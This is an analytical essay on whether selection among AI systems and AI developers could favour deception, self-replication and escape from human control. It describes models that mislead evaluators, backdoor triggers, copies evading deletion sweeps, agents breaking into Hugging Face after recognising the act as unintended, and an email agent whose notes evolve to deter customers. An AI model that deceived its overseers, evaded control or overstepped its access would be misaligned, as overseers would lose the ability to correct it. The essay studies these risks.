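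Formal models now exist, though none supports a figure like 80 per cent. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. It represents evolution as an endlessly branching tree of programs, because a redesigned AI might have little in common with its parent and would almost never change back into it.

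Self-designing AI programs change enormously between generations, so they won't necessarily become steadily better at winning computing power. Harris shows that their success may even decline towards zero. It converges on the highest level they can reach if success has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. In biology, by contrast, average success doesn't fall when there is no mutation. If the number of copies is the trait in the Price equation, the transmission term vanishes and the average rises by Var(w)/w̄, which can't be negative.

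His result about deception bears on Cowen's first assumption. If people reward programs for being useful, and a program can gain extra resources by also fooling them, evolution selects for both usefulness and deception. Pleasing people is therefore less reassuring than Cowen suggested. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks instead of relying on human judgement. That would remove one reason for deceiving people, but a program that gains computing power by proving theorems is under no pressure to accept correction.

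Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, come closer to what Cowen asked for because their model includes human responses. They call an AI "aligned" if it uses some of its resources to help humans, and "self-directed" if it uses all of them to copy itself. This definition of alignment is broader than doing what a principal wants. In their model, helping humanity in general gives an AI no advantage over its rivals, because they also benefit from a richer human population without contributing to it.

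Helping people can help AI systems survive disasters. Copies of one model share weights and computers, so they may all fail together, and people then decide which systems to restore. Being rescued could matter more than growing faster. In a hypothetical example, one line of AIs triples every year but disappears in a bad year, while another only doubles but keeps half its copies in a bad year because people rescue it. After nine good years and one bad one, a single copy of the helpful kind has become 256, and the faster kind is extinct. Selection can therefore favour at least some help if people are more likely to rescue AIs that have helped them.

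Selection favours helpful AIs only under certain conditions. If people are too bad at telling helpful AIs from the rest, selection favours no help at all. The same happens if AIs can restore themselves well enough, even if human judgement is perfect. Checking AIs also takes effort while everyone shares the benefit, so people may leave it to others. Even when selection favours some help, it may be too little for humans to survive. Penalties don't easily solve the problem, because if evaluation is imperfect, very harsh ones can make faking or evasion more advantageous than real compliance. Alignment that people impose by restricting AIs can wear away once the restrictions end.

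*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports a compatible result from a simulation. No single intervention kept deceptive beliefs from taking over a population of models without greatly reducing the models' success, but combining better evaluators with adaptive tests did.

The models Cowen wanted therefore exist, or at least cover his first assumption. Lo and Zhao's rewards and penalties serve some of the functions of contracts, though they aren't the contracts he had in mind. The models support a conditional version of Hendrycks's worry. Selection can favour helpful systems or deceptive ones, depending largely on how well people can tell them apart. Nobody has measured that for real AI systems well enough to use the result in these models.

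### Buyers as breeders

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to a different part of the argument. In *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in an abstract "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble textbook natural selection. The dimensions include how faithful the copying is, how gradually success changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

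AI development differs greatly from textbook Darwinian selection. Companies borrow ideas from each other's models, so lines of descent mix. Improvements often come in leaps. Above all, intelligent people design the variants and choose which to keep. The more foresight directs selection, the less Darwinian it is, and the less we can infer about AI from evolution in nature.

Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. This process satisfied all of Lewontin's conditions and produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI undergoes selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. If buyers want docile AI systems, selection may produce them. But domesticated systems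 aren't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and selection could likewise give an army vicious AI systems.

Hendrycks had anticipated something like this, arguing in an appendix that people who choose under competitive pressure select what keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would ideally want. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can favour safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because people can use it for almost anything and its developers don't understand its inner workings. But they don't think either fact makes selection favour selfishness.

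The aviation example is less reassuring when applied to AI. Passengers can avoid a dangerous airline because crashes make the news, but whether an AI accepts correction only becomes apparent when somebody tries to correct it, and a customer may never need to. Foresight also doesn't guarantee that breeders get only what they want. People bred bulldogs for big heads and flat faces, and now many of the dogs struggle to breathe and vets deliver most litters by caesarean section. Although the breeders had complete control over reproduction, selecting for looks also produced these health problems.

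Boudry and Friederich also consider AIs that notice what people are selecting for and hide their selfishness. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is right about deliberate deception, but selection can also favour deception that isn't deliberate. In Harris's model, programs that happen to mislead evaluators get more resources, even if they have never wanted anything. Boudry and Friederich's better reply is that developers would probably notice a gradual increase and select against it, though this depends on how much evaluators can see.

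They do agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could quickly produce dangerous systems if AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. How reassuring their argument is therefore depends on who controls the copying. Researchers also discussed this question in an exchange in *PNAS* in 2026.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o illustrates both sides of this dispute. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model, then the default in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively. OpenAI later admitted that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after the release.

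OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but its scores on standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

Users' approval affected the model in two ways. Their ratings helped to change its behaviour, which belongs in the transmission term. The trial helped OpenAI choose between the new version and the old one, which is selection. Both pushed towards a system that pleased people, as Cowen had expected. Two years earlier Hendrycks had warned that rewarding AIs for human approval could produce a "yes man". OpenAI recognised the problem only after the public complained about what its own measurements had missed.

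On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some described it as losing a friend. Within about a week, OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers. Users had protected GPT-4o without it having to do anything itself. Hendrycks had also predicted this, writing that people would become attached to charming AIs and be outraged at suggestions to destroy them.

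OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that the model had contributed to suicides. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, but that figure was low partly because the company had already removed the option for most users.

Users selected for warmth and agreement. OpenAI overrode them when it withdrew the April update and again when it retired the model, but in August it gave in to them. Boudry and Friederich can fairly point out that nobody selected for a machine that wanted to dominate people, and that buyers chose something closer to a docile companion. But the model was bad for some users, and their affection for it weakened the company's control over its own product. Selection for docility towards users can therefore reduce the developer's control.

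The warmth that users liked in GPT-4o also outlasted the model. About a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it was making the new model warmer because users had found it too formal. When it retired GPT-4o, it said that feedback from that model's fans had shaped later versions of GPT-5 and led it to give users more ways to adjust ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI was trying to keep the warmth without the flattery, and it could do so because it trained the successors itself.

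Overriding users also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it had a newer model to sell and few customers still used the old one. We can therefore infer little from the episode about what a company would do if an override threatened most of its income. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o only because it had never released the model's weights. If it had, the people who loved the model could have kept running it and training new versions.

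## Who controls the copying of AI systems

When a company publishes a model's weights, it gives up control over who copies them. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that losing control of copying could be dangerous long before any AI matches human intelligence. In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, they distinguish two ways AI systems could evolve. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, systems compete in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes more common whether or not anybody wants it. According to the abstract, such ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even when the systems in them are very simple. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper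 from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects.

Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction, between domesticated and feral AI, and both sides agree that letting AI systems evolve in the wild would be dangerous. They disagree about how close today's AI is to evolving in the wild and about how safe it is to breed AI.

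Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also suggest that AI could bring about a "major transition", a rare change in how life stores and passes on information, such as the origin of DNA. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, objects that the trends they cite, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution. The argument about control doesn't depend on who is right.

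### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described a small digital ecosystem he had built. He wrote one program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself, and released it into a block of computer memory he called the "soup". Programs needed memory to occupy and processor time to run. Small random errors mutated the programs, and when the soup filled up, the system deleted some of them, mostly old or faulty ones. A program succeeded if it left copies, and Ray set no other goal.

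Shorter programs had an advantage in Tierra, Ray's system, because they took less time to copy. A file distributed with the software and preserved by DiscMaster lists a descendant of only 22 instructions that could still copy itself unaided. Other programs were short because they had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. A program couldn't overwrite its neighbours, but it could run their code. Its jump instructions searched outwards for the nearest matching pattern rather than going to an exact address, so a program without copying code would jump into a neighbour's and could still reproduce. The typical parasite of this kind had 45 instructions.

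Some hosts then became resistant. Hyperparasites appeared, which captured the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, which summarises the *PNAS* paper, adds that cooperative programs evolved and cheats then invaded them.

Exploitation arose in Tierra even though nobody had selected for it and none of the programs was remotely intelligent. This is good evidence that exploitation arises easily when success depends only on leaving copies, but much weaker evidence about AI systems that have to please a customer before anyone copies them.

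### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current AI research is edging towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that breeds coding agents. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

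Each of their agents consists of a language model and some code that gives the model its tools and way of working. The model never changes, but the agents can rewrite the code. The original agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Every later agent came about in the same way:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be picked and having many children makes it less likely, but every agent keeps some chance.
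2. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools. Results were worse when Zhang and colleagues either had the original agent make all the changes or always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive. The scores are modest by 2026 standards, but because the language model stayed the same, they show how much agents can gain from inherited changes to the code around it.

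In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right, and people also wrote the rule for picking parents, which the agents cannot change. But every agent in the archive must be able to edit code, so the system always selects for the ability to make successors, along with whatever the tests measure.

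Later systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can also be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive all of an agent's descendants are. A horse breeder does something similar when she values a stallion for his foals rather than his own races. Like the breeder, the researchers still control the process as long as they decide what counts as a good result and can turn off the computers.

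### Selecting for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that breeding will keep AI under control for long. Farmers bred animals for things like wool and milk, which don't help the animals escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans can control animals largely because humans have more of it. Breeding AI may therefore close the gap in cognitive ability, "the very gap that enables human control".

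Boudry answers that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for cognitive ability, and that the programs now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence alone.

The chess example is of limited help because a chess program only gets better at chess. General-purpose agents are getting better at writing software and dealing with people, skills that would help a system avoid correction. Boudry can reply that a skill isn't a motive, but a motive needn't come from evolution. A user might supply one by telling an agent to keep a website running whatever happens.

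The claim about farm animals is also oversimplified. People bred dogs to be obedient, and the press release itself says that domestication made animals easier to control. Developers can select AI systems for both intelligence and obedience, but only if they can tell which systems are obedient.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue most forcefully that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by how they behave rather than how they work inside, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and involves some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

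Missing a flaw did less harm in dog breeding, though. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A developer who tests it on ten thousand tasks has about a one per cent chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day. A dog with an equally rare flaw can bite only the people near it, and the neighbour's dog probably has different flaws. Developers would soon notice ten failures a day, and could correct the model unless one was bad enough to stop them. Judging a model by its behaviour therefore works well for mistakes that people can survive and learn from, but badly for the ones that worry Müller and colleagues.

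### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also say that Boudry and Friederich assume somebody is in charge of copying. Müller and colleagues think selection "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology" when anybody can download and alter a model, because many people then select at once and want different things. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals for whatever gets past a filter.

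Boudry thinks the copying of AI systems looks like husbandry with many breeders. Thousands of people bred medieval wheat and dogs without a central programme. They made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and bred dogs in many different directions. He argues that having many breeders makes one selfish type of AI less likely to take over. If some people breed AI for bad purposes, the harm comes from those people, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from companies that designed them to be addictive. He sees no more reason to call such an AI selfish than to say that poodles manipulate us by being fluffy.

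Boudry is right that selection among AI systems isn't blind, but the evolution objection requires only that nobody can change where the process is going. That could be true if there are many breeders. An article at Human Progress defines domestication as control over reproduction, and counts house cats as only partly domesticated because most of them roam. A model with published weights is somewhat like a cat in this respect, because each person who has a copy can decide whether to run it, but none of them controls how many copies there will be.

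Having many different breeders is also less reassuring if they share some preferences. People may disagree about whether an AI should be chatty or formal, but nearly all of them may prefer one that finishes the job without stopping to ask permission. Selection would then push most lines in the same direction on the trait that matters for control, even without coordination.

### Antibiotics and smallpox

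Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that any attempt to control evolving AI systems will, "unless 100% efficient", select for the ability to get round it. Similarly, an incomplete course of antibiotics tends to spare the most resistant bacteria, which then multiply.

Suppose a security company regularly hunts down copies of an AI that is spreading on its own. Each sweep deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only half of those that have a trick for hiding. At first one copy in a thousand has the trick. If the survivors multiply between sweeps and those with the trick pass it on, nearly 5 per cent of copies have it after one sweep, about 71 per cent after two and more than 99 per cent after three. The sweeps make the trick common by deleting most of the copies that lack it, without teaching any copy to hide.

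Human choice can have this effect without anyone intending it. Farmers who weed rice fields by hand pull up whatever looks like a weed, so in parts of Asia a kind of barnyard grass has come to look much like young rice.

Control can succeed without being 100 per cent effective if it starts while the population is small, or if the population varies too little for any member to escape. If only ten copies exist and none has a trick for escaping deletion, a single sweep has about a 90 per cent chance of deleting them all. Health workers never vaccinated everyone against smallpox, but they found outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them, and the virus died out before it evolved a way round the vaccine.

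Boudry mostly agrees with his opponents about what would happen if AI went feral. He thinks it will probably happen at some point, by accident or on purpose, and that such systems would be very hard to eradicate. But he expects an arms race in which neither side wins for good, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. In a footnote, he acknowledges that humans are an exception, having driven several species of large animals to extinction. He replies that those animals were not very clever, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones.

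This reply makes alignment more important, because Boudry says we will need "docile, well-aligned AIs" to hunt down the feral ones. If he is right, the outcome of the arms race depends on whether alignment research succeeds with very capable systems.

### Computer viruses

Boudry's main evidence for a stalemate is that self-copying software has been spreading since the 1980s, which Boudry calls a natural experiment. Viruses and worms have had billions of machines to infect, and some change their own code to avoid detection, but they haven't brought down civilisation or even the internet. Defenders usually work out how to stop a new one long before it reaches every computer.

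The Conficker worm fits his picture quite well. It infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, and security researchers were still finding it on many machines more than a decade later, though most people have never heard of it.

Computer viruses have hardly evolved by themselves. Ray wrote in 1991 that they were capable of replication "but fortunately, not evolution". Ordinary machine code is brittle, so nearly every random change breaks the program, and Ray had to design a special language before his programs could evolve. He also ran them on a simulated computer, where they were only data, partly because he feared that programs evolving on real machines might become very hard to eradicate. Viruses that disguise their code generally do the same thing afterwards as before, and criminals write most of the real improvements. The record of computer viruses is therefore mainly a record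 of breeding by people with bad intentions. It shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers, but gives much less evidence about whether they could keep up with software that improves itself.

Language models weaken the protection that the brittleness of code gave. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the changes come from a model that can read the code and partly predict what a change will do, so many more of them work than random changes would. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also expect AI systems to acquire useful code from elsewhere, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other species.

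Size would be a serious disadvantage for feral AI. A computer virus can fit in a few kilobytes and hide on an old laptop, but the weights of a powerful model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive chips to run, so the owner of the chips may notice. An agent could avoid this by copying only its own code and calling a model over the internet, but it would then depend on the company that runs the model, which could cut off its access.

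Müller and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that report models copying themselves in test settings. They accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Self-copying removes only one obstacle, because evolution also needs useful changes that the copies can inherit. The Conficker worm copied itself without such changes and remained the same sort of nuisance.

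### Whether deception has evolved

The *PNAS* paper also points to deception in existing models and to hidden triggers, which are cues that make a model switch to harmful behaviour and that still work after safety training. Boudry complains that this passage has no reference. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately put the best-known hidden triggers into models and reported the results in 2024. Their experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but it could not show that selection had produced the behaviour, because the researchers had put it there themselves.

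Boudry thinks most apparent deception in language models is a kind of storytelling. Models learn from text written by people, who often lie, so a model will produce a lie in a situation where a person would probably tell one, just as it will produce declarations of undying love in a romance. Evidence that deception had evolved would have to show that deceptive systems left more descendants than honest ones over many generations, and that the descendants inherited the trait. Boudry believes the opposite is happening, since companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

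Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that the systems could use this leverage to gain the ability to reproduce. Boudry answers that no system would gain anything from such "deception". A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread if birds are fooled, while nothing comparable happens to a chatbot that tells a lie.

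Boudry is right about the evidence. A model's deceptive answer is almost no evidence of how its tendency to deceive arose, and none of the examples in this exchange shows that deceptive AI systems outcompeted honest ones. But he goes too far when he says that misleading people never affects how a model spreads. GPT-4o's flattery got through testing partly because users liked it, and retraining may remove only the deception that companies detect.

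For a person whom an AI has just deceived, of course, none of this matters much.

### What to do before anyone knows

Müller and colleagues argue that we shouldn't wait for certainty before acting when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people who invoke this principle often forget the harm of going without a technology. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, which left countries burning more fossil fuel, and to genetically modified rice that could have prevented blindness. He allows, though, that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

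In practice, the two sides are closer than they sound. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues go further. According to the press release, they think reproduction must stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". That seems incompatible with letting companies publish the weights of powerful models, because anyone could then copy them. Ending such publication would be a large loss, and the case for accepting it depends on how near the ecosystem scenario is, which the two sides disagree about.

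### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face together without authorisation. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* sees this as clear evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI can collapse, and compares the agents' actions to self-preservation and replication.

The incident was a failure of control, but it wasn't evolution. No one has reported that agents that were better at breaking in left more descendants than the others, or that later generations inherited what they had learned. Agents did influence one another, but in a single episode this is more like panic spreading through a crowd. Behaviour that spreads by imitation could evolve if it changed along the way and the more successful versions spread further.

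It could have become evolution if OpenAI had rewarded the agents that got in and trained new models on their behaviour. OpenAI had obvious reasons not to do this deliberately, but a developer might do it by accident if it rewarded good results without checking how the agents got them.

The attack poses a problem for both sides of the *PNAS* exchange. Boudry writes that AI has been under "total domestication" throughout its history, but the company controlled which agents it copied and still didn't control what they did that week. Müller and colleagues treat the loss of control over reproduction as the critical step, but these agents did damage while the company still controlled their copying. Better aligning the individual agents might well have prevented the attack, since they had identified it as unintended and carried on.

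### Whether a product can become a lineage

The distinction between breeding and ecology isn't much use to a regulator who has to decide about a particular product. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to *PNAS*, therefore propose asking whether a system can "become a lineage". They want assessors to look at the whole system around a model, not just the model, and to check for five properties:

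- **Replication:** the system can copy itself or start new instances.
- **Heredity:** prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist from one instance to the next.
- **Variation:** something changes those parts, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning them.
- **Selection:** rewards, test scores, sales or the ability to avoid detection make some versions more likely to persist.
- **Access:** the system can act on the world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's own procedures.

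A hypothetical but ordinary AI agent answers customers' emails for online shops. The agent can't start copies of itself, but the provider's software starts more when emails pile up. Every copy adds notes about what has worked to a shared file, which later copies read. Each night the agent rewrites the notes in several ways, and the provider keeps the version after which the fewest customers asked to speak to a human. The agent can read orders and issue refunds, but it can't rent a server.

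This ordinary product has four of the five properties and part of the remaining one. The model doesn't evolve, but the notes do. One night's version might include advice to tell customers that human staff are very busy and may take nine days to reply. If fewer customers then ask for a human, the advice stays, even though nobody at the provider decided to discourage complaints and the agent doesn't want anything. The provider is breeding the notes and, like bulldog breeders, gets traits it didn't choose along with those it did.

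Many products with a memory would do about as badly on this list, so a regulator couldn't use it alone to decide which ones to worry about. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but they don't say how much of each property is too much. The limits they suggest are more useful. They would prohibit systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and the email agent does neither. They would also require developers of high-impact systems to record how prompts, memories and tools descend from earlier ones. With such records, the provider could find the night when the advice about nine days appeared and delete that advice from every later version.

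That works while the provider has the only copy of the notes. If shops could download the notes and owners started sharing the best ones, deleting the advice from the provider's file would leave hundreds of copies in use. An owner who is pleased to be getting fewer complaints has little reason to look for the advice.

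## Whether the organisations that build AI evolve, and who steers them

The provider of the email agent might find the advice about nine days and decide to keep it. Human staff cost money, so if rival providers let their agents put customers off, an honest provider will have to charge more. A company's control over the copying of its AI systems is less reassuring if competition leaves it little choice about which ones to copy.

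AI developers can change in several ways that are easy to confuse. Firms of one kind may fail while firms of another kind survive, so the industry changes even though no individual firm does. A firm's leaders may deliberately change its policy, for instance because they fear a rival. Or a firm may gradually hand over its work, and eventually its decisions, to AI systems.

### Firms that don't breed true

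The sociologists Hannan and Freeman (1977), in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, proposed explaining changes in organisations mainly by which ones survive. They thought it was harder for managers to adapt an organisation to its surroundings than most of their colleagues assumed. A steel company can't easily use its mills for anything else, its managers see only part of what is happening, and its departments defend their budgets. If organisations mostly can't change, the mix of organisations has to change through foundings and failures.

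They borrowed an equation that ecologists use for competing species:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂)/K₁

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of two kinds of organisation, and r₁ is how fast the first kind multiplies when it has plenty of room. K₁ is how many of the first kind the environment could support without the second, and α₁₂ is how much of that room each member of the second kind takes up. Suppose investors and chip supplies could support ten cautious AI developers (K₁ = 10), and each fast developer uses as much of both as two cautious ones (α₁₂ = 2). Four fast developers would then leave room for only two cautious ones, even if nobody at the cautious developers changed their mind.

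This theory fits AI developers only loosely. *Organizational Ecology*, an overview of the field, says the theory associates superior performance with inertia, but the leading AI developers have changed a great deal. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory and now sells one of the world's most popular products. Few leading developers have failed so far, so selection through failure can't have shaped them much. Later researchers in the field also came to treat changes within existing organisations as no less important than foundings and failures.

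In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that firms evolve in any strong sense. Starting from the Price equation, he points out that selection adds up over time only if offspring resemble their parents. Corporations compete and occasionally spin off others, but much of a corporation's character comes from particular executives, who can't be copied into the spin-off. If a corporation's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, anything selection achieved more than four generations ago has faded. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage can spread over 768 generations and other genes can then build on it.

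A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in every generation selection moves the surviving firms one unit further from the original average on some trait, and that new firms inherit a fraction h of their parents' distance from that average. The new firms settle at a distance of h/(1 − h) units. If h is 0.5, that is one unit, so even after a thousand generations new firms are no further from the average than selection moves survivors in one generation. If h is 0.99, it is 99 units.

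AI developers don't seem to have high heritability (h), which is how closely new organisations resemble the ones they came from. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, which is the trait that matters here.

Yudkowsky also thinks bankruptcy supplies very little information. If half of all firms fail, that provides one bit of selection, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. Describing how a well-run company works might take hundreds of bits, and people supply nearly all of them by designing the company. He compares firms to stars. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be visible at any given time, but the survivors don't pass their longevity on to new stars.

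This argument is convincing about competition alone not building intricate organisations. But the evolution objection can rest on a weaker claim, that competition can remove caution. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines tiny self-copying robots with a circuit that makes them stop. If a mutation breaks the circuit in one robot, its descendants take over after a single step of selection, and no new machinery has to evolve. A company's caution is somewhat like that circuit. If four developers stop when their safety tests go badly and a fifth doesn't, the fifth may soon be in the lead, whether or not it ever gives rise to other companies.

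Practices can also spread without firms reproducing. Another commenter says that corporations copy each other's successful ideas, and a third replies that American manufacturers were remarkably slow to copy statistical quality control. AI developers have been quicker. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its safety policy within a few months of its announcement in 2023. Imitation is a kind of heredity that Yudkowsky's argument about firms leaves out, and it can pass on bad practices as well as good ones. If one developer drops a safeguard and prospers, its rivals can quickly do the same.

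Yudkowsky's essay suggests limiting the variation that selection needs, though he was writing about nanotechnology. He mentions a proposal to encrypt the copying instructions of tiny machines, so that any error would scramble them and no slightly different machine could reproduce. A law that held every developer to the same safety standard would do something similar, because cautious firms would no longer have to compete with careless ones. It would have to bind developers in other countries as well.

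### Copying a whole company

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks AI will give firms the heredity they lack. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. AI workers would be software, so a firm could copy them. A company with one excellent AI engineer could run a million copies of it, or put copies of a successful team to work on a thousand projects at once. Google could replace all 30,000 of its middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive. The copies would report what they learned to a central AI, which would absorb it and send out improved copies. A firm that did well could become the template for another. Patel puts the chance that this is roughly right at only 25 per cent.

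If he is right, h would be close to one, and the obstacle Yudkowsky stressed most would largely disappear. But Yudkowsky listed other conditions for cumulative selection. The firms must differ substantially in their traits and in how many offspring they leave, and new firms must keep replacing a large share of the old ones for many generations. Perfect copying works against the first condition, because a thousand identical divisions have no differences for selection to act on.

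A copy of the software also wouldn't include the data centres, the contracts or the customers' trust. Patel expects firms to depend more on secret data and models once labour is cheap to copy, so rivals would find it hard to copy a successful firm. Such a firm would be more likely to grow than to give rise to new firms like itself.

Patel asks whether one automated firm might take over the whole economy. He thinks this isn't inevitable, because a firm that plans everything internally can lose touch with reality, and profits and losses correct this. If it did happen, selection between firms would stop because only one would be left. Management might still give more computing power to the departments that performed best, but that would be selective breeding, not natural selection. AI managers would also design their improvements, as human managers do. Patel's firms would therefore still change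 mostly by design, but they would lose much less of what they had learned. Competition could act on them faster than it acts on today's firms without becoming much more like natural selection.

Patel also claims that a fully automated firm would have no principal-agent problem among its staff, since every copy would pursue the company's goals. This assumes that somebody has already solved alignment. If the AI chief executive has a slightly wrong idea of what the company is for, so do all 30,000 managers, and there is no colleague with a different outlook to notice the mistake. In a footnote he accepts that the problem would get worse between the AI managers, who would suddenly know everything, and the shareholders, who would know "roughly nothing". The shareholders could still see whether they were making money, but many firms already behave badly towards outsiders while their shareholders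 see only the profits.

### A promise that depended on rivals

No AI developer is fully automated yet, so people still decide what these companies do. A common view is that their decisions hardly matter because competition determines them. Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is probably the best evidence for this view.

Anthropic committed in the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would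 set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement that Firstpost reported, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic gave other reasons besides competition. It said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence of danger either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Some of the safeguards that future models would need might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had described a standard of security against the most capable state hackers as "currently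 not possible".

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at the frontier can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. If rivals adopted the same rule and could check each other's compliance, they might all be careful, since each would have a reason to be as long as the others were. But a single reckless competitor would free the others from their promises to delay. If each of five competitors has an independent 80 per cent chance of showing that it is safe, the chance that all five do so is about 33 per cent.

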